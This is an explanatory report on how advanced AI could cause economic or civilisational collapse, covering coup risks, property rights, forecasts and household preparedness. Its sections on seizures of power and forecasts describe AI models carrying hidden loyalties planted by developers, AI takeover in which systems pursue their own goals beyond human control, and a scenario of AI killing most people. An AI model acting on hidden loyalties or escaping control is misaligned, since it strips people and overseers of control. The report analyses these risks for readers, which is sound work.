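Political scientists disagree about how strong the original resource curse is. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Michael Ross, 2001) compared countries and found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for resource income to make them more authoritarian. Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that the harm began around 1980, after governments had taken control of oil from foreign companies. If that is right, the curse depends on whether the money goes straight to the rulers, and governments that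 tax or own AI companies could face the same risk.

### Seizures of power

AI could also help a small group take power quickly. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that anyone seizing power has so far needed help from many people, who could refuse. AI could do the work of soldiers and officials and obey every order.

A head of state might openly demand military AI that is loyal to him personally. The head of an AI company might build a secret loyalty into its models. If those models helped build later ones, the loyalty could spread to systems that governments and armies use. A small group could also keep the most capable models to itself and use them for planning and hacking before anyone else could respond. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and avoid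 giving any one group sole access to the strongest systems.

Soldiers' reluctance helped defeat martial law in South Korea. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared it on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent troops to parliament. Many soldiers moved slowly and avoided force, whereas obedient machines might have sealed the building in minutes. Lawmakers got inside, some by climbing the fence, and voted 190 to 0 to overturn the order. The country's main share index fell by only 1.4% the next day.

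Investors may even welcome a coup. Girardi and Bowles (2018) studied daily share prices in Santiago around the 1973 military coup that brought Augusto Pinochet to power in Chile. Prices rose by more than researchers had found after any comparable political change, probably because investors expected the new rulers to protect private companies. Pinochet's government went on to kill or "disappear" about 3,000 people.

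### Why people might keep their influence

People who can't work can still vote. Most people over 65 in rich democracies have stopped working, yet governments don't neglect them. The US government spends more than twice as much on Social Security and Medicare, which mainly serve the elderly, as it does on its armed forces. If AI put most people out of work, a majority of voters would want generous benefits, and a fast-growing economy could afford them.

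This is the best evidence against Kulveit and colleagues' argument, but it comes from societies where pensioners have working children and workers expect to grow old. An election also removes a government only if it agrees to leave or others force it out. If AI ran the army and the tax office, and a president lost an election and refused to go, voters would depend on what the AI's developers had trained it to do.

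A legislature could require military and government AI to refuse illegal orders, and the AI might do so more reliably than human soldiers. But the law would have to be in force, and someone would have to be able to check compliance, before any leader has AI that can ignore the law.

Ownership could replace some of the income and influence that people now get from work. Shares are too concentrated to do this for most people today, because the richest tenth of American households own almost nine-tenths of them. Norway has a more equal model. Its government has invested most of its oil income in a fund worth about $2 trillion, or roughly $350,000 for each resident, and elected politicians decide how much to spend each year.

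Norway is also the best-known resource-rich state that stayed democratic. It already had a long-established parliament and an honest civil service when prospectors found a large oilfield in 1969. Botswana had neither advantage when it began to mine diamonds soon after independence in 1966, but it has held regular elections, and in 2024 the party that had governed for 58 years lost and left office peacefully. In Kuwait, by contrast, the emir suspended the elected parliament in May 2024 for up to four years, while the state continued to receive oil revenue.

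The experience of Norway and Botswana suggests that institutions can survive a windfall, especially if they were strong before it arrived. But most Norwegian adults have jobs and pay income tax, and Botswana's mines still depend on workers, so neither country shows what would happen if a state stopped needing its people.

### Would property rights survive?

Owning enough shares might make up for losing a job to AI, but shares are worth something to their owner only as long as courts and officials enforce the claim. OpenAI has warned its investors that "it may be difficult to know what role money will play" after human-level AI.

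Laine argued in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024) that wealth would become more important. Today a rich person who wants to achieve something has to find and persuade talented people to help, and a talented person with no money can become rich. If money could buy any amount of AI labour, the rich would need nobody's help, and people without savings would have nothing to sell. Trammell and Patel (2025) argue similarly in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that if machines can do all the work, nearly all income goes to the owners of machines, and those who start with more can reinvest more. At a return of 20% a year, $100,000 grows to about $620,000 in ten years, while someone with no savings and no wage still has nothing. Trammell and Patel therefore want governments to tax capital heavily and to coordinate so that owners can't avoid the tax by moving capital abroad.

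All of this assumes that property rights hold. The economist Robin Hanson gave a reason to expect this in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). AI systems would need laws to keep the peace and trade with one another, and if they took everything humans owned, no AI could be sure it wouldn't be the next victim. Workers today could band together and seize retirees' savings, but they don't, partly because the same laws protect their own.

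The history of the Cherokee is a strong objection. They had a written constitution, and in 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over their land. The federal government forced them out anyway in 1838, and about 4,000 of some 16,000 people died. Contracts between settlers remained valid throughout, and sales of public land had boomed a few years earlier. The settlers respected one another's property while taking that of a weaker group, and AI systems or their owners might do the same.

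Owners could also lose out gradually. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, compares future human shareholders to Europe's landed aristocrats, who owned a great deal when industrialisation began but lost their economic and political power to people who ran more productive businesses. If AI made all the business decisions, human owners might not understand what they owned well enough to notice they were being cheated.

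A different view is that wealth would matter less because there would be plenty for everyone. If output per person grew 20-fold, a government could give everyone today's average income by taxing 5% of output. Richer people would still get the best land, and perhaps more influence over the government, but nobody would need savings to eat. This depends on the government wanting to share, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

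Neither side can prove its case, because no legal system has ever had to protect owners who contributed nothing to production or defence. Property rights seem likely to last as long as governments answer to voters or to a broad group of owners. A small group that seized power could cancel anyone's shares. If AI systems seized power, human property claims might have no force at all.

### Why a stock index is a poor alarm

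Investors who fear a civilisational collapse have little reason to sell their shares, because the bonds or bank deposits they could hold instead would fail too. Unlike a bet on a recession, a correct bet on the end of the banking system might never be paid out. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when nuclear war seemed possible within days, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by only about 3% before it recovered.

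A fear of collapse could still lower share prices if people decided to save less and spend more while they could. But AI might raise expected profits at the same time. Suppose investors demand an extra percentage point of return because they see a 1% chance each year that a collapse will wipe out their shares. The textbook formula for share prices then gives these values for a share that pays a $4 dividend:

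| | Required return (r) | Expected growth (g) | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No risk of collapse** | 7% | 4% | $133 |
| **1% yearly risk of collapse** | 8% | 4% | $100 |
| **Same risk, and AI adds 1 point to growth** | 8% | 5% | $133 |
| **Same risk, and AI adds 1.5 points to growth** | 8% | 5.5% | $160 |

In the last row, the share price has risen by a fifth, even though the chance of a collapse within 20 years has gone from zero to about 18%.

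A stock index also leaves out much of what people need to survive. The S&P 500 weights companies by market value, and by late 2025 a few technology giants made up about a third of it. Public water systems, police forces and most hospitals aren't in it. A city can lose all three, as New Orleans did in 2005, with hardly any effect on the profits of the country's largest companies.

Inflation can make an index even more misleading. In 2007 Zimbabwe's share prices rose faster in local currency than almost any in the world, while the country's shops ran out of food. A severe enough crisis may also close the market, leaving no prices to watch. The New York Stock Exchange closed on 31 July 1914, as war spread across Europe, and did not fully reopen for more than four months.

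A stock index gives false alarms too. American shares lost over a fifth of their value on 19 October 1987, but no recession followed. How long essential services take to recover from each failure would be a better warning sign. In November 2026, flights resumed the same evening and email was back within a day. If repairs began to take weeks, that would be a reason to worry even if share prices were at a record high.

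## How likely do forecasters think each outcome is?

Economists expect rapid AI progress to raise growth. The median AI expert in a mid-2026 survey put the chance of a worldwide AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1%, even if AI advances rapidly, though some well-known researchers are far more worried. None of these forecasts exactly covers economic or civilisational collapse, and none estimates how likely the two are to happen together.

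### What economists expect

The most detailed economic forecasts come from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran between October 2025 and February 2026. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests) and 401 members of the American public.

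Respondents considered three scenarios for AI's abilities by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and is as cheap and reliable as a human. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

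They then forecast the US economy, first overall and then assuming rapid progress. These are the median forecasts of yearly growth for 2045–49:

| | Overall | With rapid AI progress | Likely range with rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Economists** | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| **AI experts** | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| **Superforecasters** | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| **Public** | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

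A typical respondent thought growth had an 80% chance of landing in the range in the last column.

If AI progressed rapidly, economists expected the share of adults who have or want a job to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. AI would account for about half of that fall, or 10 million jobs. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), they expected unemployment of only 6%. They also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth, up from 71%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that unemployment could reach 10–20% within five years, which is below the American peak in the Depression.

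These forecasts describe a country growing richer and more unequal rather than collapsing. Economists put the pessimistic end of their range for 2025–29 at 1.2% growth a year, which would leave the economy 6% larger after five years. A lasting fall in output would be in the worst tenth of outcomes, and the survey had no question about how likely the different outcomes in that tenth were. Its main questions were about growth, productivity, work and wealth shares, so it also provides little information about share prices, bonds or the dollar.

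Other reasons for caution are that only about 3% of the experts the researchers contacted finished the survey, which took eight hours on average, and that economists have failed to predict most recessions even a year ahead. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed more about what powerful AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive, so faster AI progress will not settle the disagreement by itself.

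### Bets on default, inflation and crashes

Prediction platforms cover narrower events. Metaculus users earn points for accurate forecasts, while Polymarket users bet money. A Polymarket contract that pays $1 if an event happens and sells for 5 cents implies a chance of about 5%.

In late 2024, 107 forecasters gave a median forecast of 7% on Metaculus' question *Will annual US inflation reach 100% in any year before 2050?*, or about 0.3% a year. Inflation of 100% halves the value of money in a year, so one such year would fall short of the two-thirds loss that counts as an economic collapse, but two in a row would exceed it.

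Forecasts have put a low probability on a US government default. In Metaculus' *Will the United States default on its sovereign debt before 2024?* (2023), 183 forecasters put the chance at 0.1%, and the US did not default. In early June 2026, ClearMarket's *Will the US default on its debt by 2027?*, which copies prices from Polymarket, showed a 4.5% chance of a default by the end of the year.

The second figure is probably too high. People had bet only about $15,000 on that question. Someone certain that the government would pay could stake $95.50 to get back $100, a gain of 4.7% over seven months. That is a small reward for tying up money and trusting the platform, so few people bother to push the price down. A default could also be mild, since bondholders would lose very little if Congress delayed raising the debt limit and they got their money three days late.

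Forecasters on the platforms think an AI crash is more likely. ClearMarket's *AI bubble burst in 2026?* showed a 21% chance in early June, with over $2 million traded. Polymarket's *AI bubble burst by...?* resolves to "yes" only if at least three events from a list happen within 90 days. The list includes Nvidia's shares falling 50% from their peak and a fund of chipmakers' shares falling 40%. Those falls would hurt technology investors, but they could happen without a recession and reverse within a year or two.

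The closest forecasting question to one about public order is whether the United States will have a civil war. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of one before 2031 at 4%. Bettors on Manifold, which uses play money, put the chance of one before 2030 at 13%. Manifold's estimate is higher even though it covers a shorter period, so at least one of the estimates must be badly wrong, unless the platforms define civil war very differently.

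### Forecasts of catastrophe

Surveys of catastrophic risk usually ask about deaths. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of June to October 2022, catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, from any cause. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The median forecast for a catastrophe caused by AI was 12% among AI experts and about 2% among superforecasters.

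Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that human-level general AI exists, while experts gave 9%. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, by the organisers at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that AI has since improved faster on standard tests than participants expected. That makes their low estimates of AI risk less reassuring, though they could have misjudged the speed of progress and still be right about its dangers.

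The institute asked a different panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's chance of an AI-related catastrophe, again defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow AI progress** | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| **Rapid AI progress** | 1% | 5% | 10% |

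If AI progress is rapid, the median forecast for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15%. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was to kill as many as a tenth of humanity, and some expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act before one that large occurred.

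These numbers aren't a direct measure of the chance of civilisational collapse. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity, over 800 million people, might leave most governments standing. And a collapse that left 165 million people without reliable food, water, protection or a working state would count as civilisational even if most of them survived.

The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. They most often expected cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure. But the threshold is low enough that Hurricane Katrina passed both limits, and the question again combines economic and human losses.

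Experts also saw a roughly 25% chance that rapid AI progress would leave two more of the world's ten largest economies under authoritarian rule by 2040. That would be a political disaster but not necessarily an economic or civilisational collapse, because authoritarian states can keep basic services running.

### What changed in November 2026

METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI was helping with the research. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027", brought its forecasts forward within days. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually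 every task before 2028. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives AI able to replace the best researchers slightly less than an even chance of arriving in 2027.

These forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, so using them to estimate the risk of either collapse requires assumptions about AI's effects. To roughly estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100, we can combine them with the panel's catastrophe figures and treat anything short of rapid progress as slow. If rapid progress has a 14% chance, as economists estimated, the risk is 0.14 × 10% + 0.86 × 2%, or about 3%. If it has a 50% chance, which is something like the AI Futures Project's view, the risk is about twice as high, at 6%.

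Paul Christiano's estimates are much higher. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, helped invent a standard method for training AI on human feedback, and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than 1%, and higher if developers take no precautions that slow them down. He also gave a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano, lecturing in Toronto, called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

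If a takeover requires superintelligence, Christiano's one-year figures imply about a 30% chance that superintelligence leads to a takeover within that year. The 2026 panel gave AI only a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2050, even if AI progressed rapidly. The two figures measure different events, but Christiano seems to disagree with the panel about both how dangerous such systems would be and how soon they will arrive.

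Christiano defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals with no human able to stop them. He thinks many people could well die. His 10% estimate therefore covers futures in which civilisation collapses, everyone dies, or people still have food and electricity but no say in how the world is run.

Personal estimates of extinction vary even more. In early 2025, Growiec and Prettner collected estimates ranging from 0% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to nearly 100% (the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky). Metaculus users gave a 9% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with about 8 percentage points of that due to AI. Because estimates differ so widely, an average depends mostly on who is asked.

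### Scenarios without odds

Some researchers describe possible futures without saying how likely they are. The IMF did this in December 2025 at a workshop with the University of Virginia's Economics of Transformative AI Initiative. Between 45 and 50 people, most of them IMF staff, worked in six groups and looked five years ahead, first assuming that policies stayed the same and then that governments responded.

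Both scenarios assumed that AI would match human experts within five years. The organisers took this assumption from the leaders of AI companies, whose timelines are much shorter than those in most economic forecasts. The scenarios differed only in how quickly people adopted the technology.

In the exercise, both slow and fast adoption of AI threaten lenders. Regulation, public hostility and infrastructure shortages hold AI back in the slow scenario. Investors lose confidence in 2027 after disappointing returns, and companies that borrowed to build data centres get into trouble. In the fast scenario, AI replaces workers across the economy. People who lose their jobs struggle to repay their loans, and banks that lent heavily to consumers suffer losses, much as in Citrini's imagined crash.

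Barhoumi and colleagues report that participants expected fast adoption to shrink the tax base just as the need for welfare and cybersecurity spending grew. Participants saw state capacity as the main limit on a good outcome. A country could cushion the shock if it can find the new profits, tax them and send money quickly to people without jobs. Otherwise, it could end up with slow growth, a smaller tax base and a less stable economy.

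The exercise treated state capacity as a matter of degree and didn't examine what would happen if it failed. The published scenarios don't include a sovereign default, a currency people stop accepting, or unpaid police and nurses. They helped find weak points in taxation and finance, but they stop before the stage where an economic collapse might become a civilisational one.

"AI 2027", which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, describes a scenario with two possible endings. In both, the US stock market rises by 30% in 2026 while junior programmers struggle to find work. The government works ever more closely with the leading AI company, and after a leak in 2027 a small committee of officials and executives takes charge of the project. In one ending, the economy booms until AI systems kill nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030, so an investor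 watching share prices would have had no warning. In the other, the company slows down and builds AI it can control, which makes people rich but leaves enormous power with the committee.

AI 2027's predictions about AI progress have held up better than its stock market prediction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, an estimate they later raised to 75%. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues thought that AI was speeding up research as much as the scenario had predicted for April 2027. At the end of that month, the S&P 500 was up about 7% for the year, compared with the 30% the scenario had predicted.

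### When is extinction risk worth taking?

Growiec and Prettner use an economic model to address a different question: how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for the wealth that AI could bring. In their best case, an AI that shares human goals runs a fully automated economy, and output grows about as fast as computing hardware, which they put at 20–30% a year. At 25%, the economy doubles roughly every three years. In the bad cases, an AI with other goals takes over, and humanity dies out immediately or later.

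The answer depends on how much extra wealth can improve a life. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year of life is worth 10 points today and nothing after extinction. If unlimited wealth could raise its value to 12, the gamble would be worthwhile only if the risk of extinction were below about 17%, because 0.83 × 12 is roughly 10. If wealth could raise it to 100, the gamble would be worthwhile at a risk of up to 90%.

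Growiec and Prettner think each extra dollar brings less benefit than the last, up to a ceiling. They conclude that humanity should spend heavily to reduce even a small risk of extinction, and in many cases should not build transformative AI. If the benefit has no ceiling, the possible gains can outweigh that risk, though spending on safety is still very valuable.

The paper concentrates on AI takeover and leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse. It also gives no probability for an economic crash that people survive, so someone worried about their pension can learn little from it.

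### The missing forecast

To help people prepare, forecasts need to include the probability that the two kinds of collapse occur together. The surveys above include questions conditional on the speed of AI progress, but none on the chance of civilisational collapse given an economic one. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its AI panel about technology companies' share values in one round, according to its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, and about catastrophe in a later round, in mid-2026.

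Forecasting platforms can handle conditional questions like this. In Metaculus' *U.S. Debt Default Before 2024?*, 69 forecasters estimated the chance that a Democrat would win the 2024 presidential election. They gave 55% if the government defaulted first and 53% if it didn't. The government didn't default, so Metaculus cancelled the first forecast and scored only the second. Most forecasts of what follows an economic collapse would be cancelled in the same way, so forecasters would rarely find out whether they were right.

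Here is what such a forecast could look like, with invented figures. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of economic collapse in the next ten years, a 3% chance of civilisational collapse, and an 8% chance of civilisational collapse if there is an economic one. The chance of both is 8% of 20%, or 1.6%, and the rest follows by subtraction:

| | Civilisational collapse | No civilisational collapse | Total |
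|---|---|---|---|
| **Economic collapse** | 1.6% | 18.4% | 20% |
| **No economic collapse** | 1.4% | 78.6% | 80% |
| **Total** | 3% | 97% | 100% |

In this example, 92% of economic collapses happen without a civilisational collapse (18.4 out of 20), and 47% of civilisational collapses happen without an economic one (1.4 out of 3). Civilisational collapse is still more likely with an economic collapse (8%) than without one (under 2%).

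The third figure is essential because the 20% and the 3% alone would allow the chance of civilisational collapse given an economic one to be anything from 0% to 15%. The two never happen together if that chance is 0%, whereas every civilisational collapse comes with an economic one if it is 15%. In the second case, preventing all economic collapses might prevent civilisational collapse too.

But they might not, because the table doesn't show what causes what. A war could cause both, as many wars have. It would be better to ask forecasters how likely essential services are to fail within, say, three years of the start of an economic collapse, in a country that wasn't already at war.

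### What market prices can and can't reveal

Market prices contain some information about economic collapse, because investors can buy contracts that pay out when prices fall or borrowers default. Suppose a contract costs $5 and pays $100 if a share index is two-thirds below its current value in five years. Ignoring interest, that price suggests a 5% chance of such a fall. But $100 is worth more to someone who has just lost most of their savings. If buyers value it twice as much in a crash, they would pay $5 even if the chance were only 2.5%.

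Insurance against a government default works similarly. If it costs 0.3% of the debt each year, and lenders would lose half their money in a default, the price implies about a 0.6% chance of default each year. Contracts on US government debt usually pay in euros, because a default might also reduce the value of the dollar.

At the end of 2025, ordinary ten-year US bonds yielded about 2.3 percentage points more than inflation-protected ones, which suggests that investors expected inflation of roughly 2.3% a year. A small chance of disaster is hard to detect in this figure. If investors thought there was a 3% chance that inflation would make the ordinary bonds worthless within ten years, they would want only about 0.3 percentage points more a year, and other influences on yields could easily hide that difference.

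Insurance against civilisational collapse is much harder to price because the seller would be unable to pay. Suppose a contract promises $100 in any economic collapse. In the table above, economic collapse has a 20% chance, which includes a 1.6% chance that civilisation collapses too and the buyer gets nothing. The contract is therefore worth $18.40, ignoring interest and how much more people value money in a crash. If the chance of both collapses rose to 5% while the total chance of economic collapse stayed at 20%, the contract's value would fall to $15 even though the world had become more dangerous.

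A risk of extinction and faster growth can both raise interest rates, so high rates don't show which one investors expect. Growiec and Prettner quote a warning that Metaculus forecasts are probably too optimistic about human survival, because nobody would be left to lose points if humanity went extinct. The 2022 tournament tried to get around this by rewarding participants for predicting what other forecasters would say. This can encourage careful answers, but it can't correct a mistake that all the forecasters share.

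Another solution is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity still exists on 1 January 2030. Someone with no fear of extinction could have accepted Yudkowsky's side as an ordinary loan, because doubling $100 over 13 years requires a return of only about 5.5% a year after inflation, roughly what shares have earned over long periods. The terms therefore don't imply even odds of extinction.

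The prices of things useful in a collapse might be more informative, because their owners could use them without needing anyone to pay out. If many people feared a breakdown of supplies, they might bid up the price of farmland with its own water. But farmland prices also depend on crop prices, interest rates and taxes, so a rise would be hard to interpret.

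## What should a household prepare for each outcome?

A household preparing for an economic collapse mainly needs accessible savings, low monthly costs and more than one way to earn a living. For a failure of essential services, it needs enough water, food, medicine and cash to last from a few days to a few weeks. Few preparations help much with both, and no household can store enough to replace what a state provides if the state stops functioning for years.

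### One test for every preparation

A household can compare preparations by asking whether each would still work if asset prices fell sharply, money lost most of its value, payments stopped for days or weeks, or public order failed for months.

| | Asset prices fall | Money loses its value | Payments stop | Public order fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Insured deposits** | Yes, up to the limit | No | Not until payments resume | No |
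| **Shares** | No | Partly, because companies can raise prices | No | No |
| **Government bonds** | Usually | Only if their payments rise with inflation | No | No |
| **Gold** | Often | Yes | Rarely, because few shops take it | Perhaps, for barter |
| **Digital currency** | Bitcoin no, dollar tokens usually | Dollar tokens yes, if the dollar itself is sound | Only with power, internet and a willing seller | Hardly |
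| **Low debt** | Yes | Little benefit, because inflation shrinks fixed debts anyway | Little benefit | Little benefit |
| **Banknotes** | Yes | No | Yes, until they run out | Briefly |
| **Stored food and water** | Little benefit | Yes, until they run out | Yes, until they run out | Yes, until they run out |
| **Medicines** | Little benefit | Yes, until they run out | Yes, until they run out | Yes, until they run out |
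| **Practical skills** | Yes, if people will pay for them | Yes, for barter | Somewhat | Yes |
| **Neighbours** | Yes, for loans and childcare | Yes | Yes, for credit and shared supplies | Yes |

Nothing that depends on a bank, a company or a government works in a civilisational collapse (the last column). The supplies that would still be useful then would barely help someone who had lost their pension in an economic collapse.

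Gold is most useful for keeping its value when a currency fails, though many people buy it as protection against every kind of disaster. Its price fell by about 30% between March and November 2008, as investors sold whatever they could to raise money. The protection gold offers also depends on the law. In 1933 the US government ordered people to hand over most of their gold coins and bars for $20.67 an ounce, and the next January it raised the official price to $35.

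### Savings, debts and deposits

The person from the start of this report earns $4,000 a month and has $200,000 in shares. If they spend $3,000 a month on essentials, they would need $18,000 to cover six months without a job. They could raise that by selling 9% of their shares before a crash, but after an 80% fall they would have to sell 45% and would then miss much of any recovery. Keeping an income reserve of $18,000 in a bank account avoids this forced sale. If shares would earn 5 percentage points a year more than the deposit, the reserve costs $900 a year in lost returns.

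A six-month reserve may be too small if AI has taken over a person's whole occupation, since employers might not rehire when the economy recovers. The reserve then pays for retraining or a move to a cheaper home. A couple who work in the same industry need a larger reserve because they could both lose their jobs at once. Cutting monthly costs has the same effect as saving more, because $18,000 lasts six months at $3,000 a month but nine months at $2,000.

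Debt payments are often the hardest cost to cut. A fixed interest rate at least keeps them predictable, while a rise of 3 percentage points on a $200,000 variable-rate mortgage adds about $6,000 a year. If prices and wages double, a fixed payment takes half as much of a worker's income as before, but a worker who has lost their job still owes all of it. Debts in a foreign currency are more dangerous. When the króna lost half its value in 2008, the debts of Icelanders with loans linked to other currencies roughly doubled.

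Deposit insurance repays customers up to a limit if their bank fails. The limit per person at each bank is $250,000 for each type of account in the United States, £120,000 in Britain and €100,000 in the European Union. Someone with €150,000 in one EU bank has €50,000 above the limit, and would lose almost €25,000 of that on the terms Cyprus imposed in 2013. Splitting the money evenly between two separately licensed banks would protect all of it.

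Deposit insurance covers the failure of a bank, but not always the failure of a company through which customers deposit money at the bank. When the American financial technology firm Synapse went bankrupt in 2024, more than 100,000 people lost access to their money for months, although it was supposed to be in insured banks. Deposit insurance also doesn't protect against rising prices, because it guarantees only an amount in dollars or euros.

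Diversification means spreading savings so that no single failure ruins them. Suppose large AI companies make up a third of an index fund. If their shares fall by 78%, as the Nasdaq did after 2000, and everything else falls by 10%, the fund loses about a third of its value. Jobs matter too, because someone who works for an AI company and keeps their savings in its shares could lose both at the same time.

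The essay *Keeping Capital is the Challenge* argues that ordinary investors need only know to diversify and hold for the long term, and that powerful AI will make it even more pointless to trade against professionals. It predicts that defending what they own will be harder than investing it, as reliable information becomes scarcer. A cheap first step is to keep paper copies of account statements, which help prove a claim if records are lost or a fraudster empties an account.

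### AI shares as insurance against losing a job

If AI makes its owners rich by replacing workers, a worker could buy shares in AI companies as insurance. The gains on the shares would make up for some of the lost pay.

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this idea. Chen is an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, but AI agents wrote almost all of the paper from Chen's outline. In the model, there is a small chance each year of a "singularity", meaning a sudden jump in what AI can do. If it happens, total output rises by 50%, but the typical household's share of it halves, so the household can consume 25% less than before. Dividends rise to 3.2 times their old level at AI companies and 1.2 times at other companies.

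Investors in the model expect this and bid up AI shares. With a 1% yearly chance of a singularity and no risk of extinction, they pay 26.5 times the yearly dividend for AI shares and 13.3 times for others. A risk of extinction makes the insurance less attractive, because nobody would be left to collect. If a fifth of singularities kill everyone, AI shares sell for 20.5 times their yearly dividend.

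At those high prices, AI shares provide only limited insurance. With no extinction risk, $20,000 buys AI shares that pay about $750 a year, or other shares that pay about $1,500. After a singularity, the AI shares pay about $2,400 and the others $1,800. To replace a salary of $48,000 from dividends alone, a worker would have needed about $400,000 in AI shares beforehand, which people who depend most on their wages rarely have.

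The model also leaves out some of the ways the insurance could fail. In an AI bust like the dotcom crash, $20,000 of AI shares could shrink to $4,400 just as the owner lost their job in the recession. AI could also replace the worker without enriching shareholders, if competition passed the gains on to customers. Chen also stresses that much of the profit may go to founders, private investors and companies that don't exist yet, whose shares the public can't buy. Chen admits that one of the paper's results, about when households would want to block AI development, is incorrect as written, but the share prices above don't depend on it.

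The insurance would pay nothing if property rights failed. Lermen (2026) argues in *On Owning Galaxies* that even an AI that strictly obeyed the law could persuade people to sign away their property, and that an AI that cared about everyone might see no reason to preserve today's distribution of wealth. A commenter on the essay replies that if developers get AI to follow their published rules and the law, the present system could continue and money could keep its value.

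In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive, like Hanson, thinks self-interest would protect human owners, much as it helps stop the other 49 American states from seizing Alaska's roughly $1 trillion in wealth.

A failure of property rights would wipe out bonds and deposits as well as shares, so that risk is a reason not to rely on financial assets alone. The risk of an AI bust is a better reason to limit AI shares in particular.

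### Official advice on supplies

Britain launched its "Be Ready" campaign on 22 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Households encouraged to take small, simple steps to stay prepared* (2026) presents it as the start of a three-year effort, aimed at events such as severe storms rather than AI. If most households can look after themselves for three days, emergency services can concentrate on people who can't. France, Ireland and the Netherlands also advise households to prepare for three days.

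The campaign's checklist, *Be ready for emergencies*, recommends three litres of drinking water per person per day, with more for cooking and washing. A family of four would need 36 litres for drinking alone over three days. The checklist also recommends food that needs no refrigeration or cooking, a torch, a battery or wind-up radio, a charged power bank, a first aid kit, essential medicines, and cash in notes and coins. It advises parents of babies to keep ready-made formula, because they might not be able to boil water safely. It suggests building up supplies gradually during normal shopping and checking them every six months.

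The European Commission set a similar minimum in March 2025, when it promised guidelines to make people self-sufficient for at least 72 hours. Cyprus Mail's *EU tells the public to hold 72 hours of emergency supplies* (2025) reports that the commissioner in charge, Hadja Lahbib, accepted that the main dangers differ by country but wanted all citizens to prepare.

The Swedish Civil Defence and Resilience Agency's *Basics of home preparedness* recommends more supplies, enough for at least a week, and these must also be enough for a war. The agency says nobody can predict exactly what happens after that, but a week gives society time to gather its resources. At three litres per person a day, the family of four would need 84 litres of water. People who take prescription medicines can often collect a month's supply.

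*Home preparedness*, from Sweden's emergency information service Krisinformation, also suggests that neighbours set up a shared store of supplies, exchange phone numbers on paper, work out who might need extra help, and practise cooking together outdoors without electricity.

### How much cash to keep

Sweden's advice on cash is also unusually specific. *Recommendations to the general public regarding payments*, from Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, sets a benchmark of 1,000 kronor (roughly €90) in cash per adult. The bank intends this sum to cover a week of essential purchases, according to its *New recommendations for public payment preparedness*. Capital Business' *Sweden's central bank urges households to keep cash reserves amid global uncertainty* (2026) reports that just over 40% of households already had that much.

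The Riksbank also recommends having cards from two different networks, such as Visa and Mastercard, and a mobile payment service. People should carry physical cards and know their PINs, because some shops can accept a card and PIN when the internet is down. An agreement to extend such offline payments was due to take effect on 1 July 2026, according to the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026* (2026). For someone whose bank has an outage, a second card from another bank may be the most useful preparation, and it is often free.

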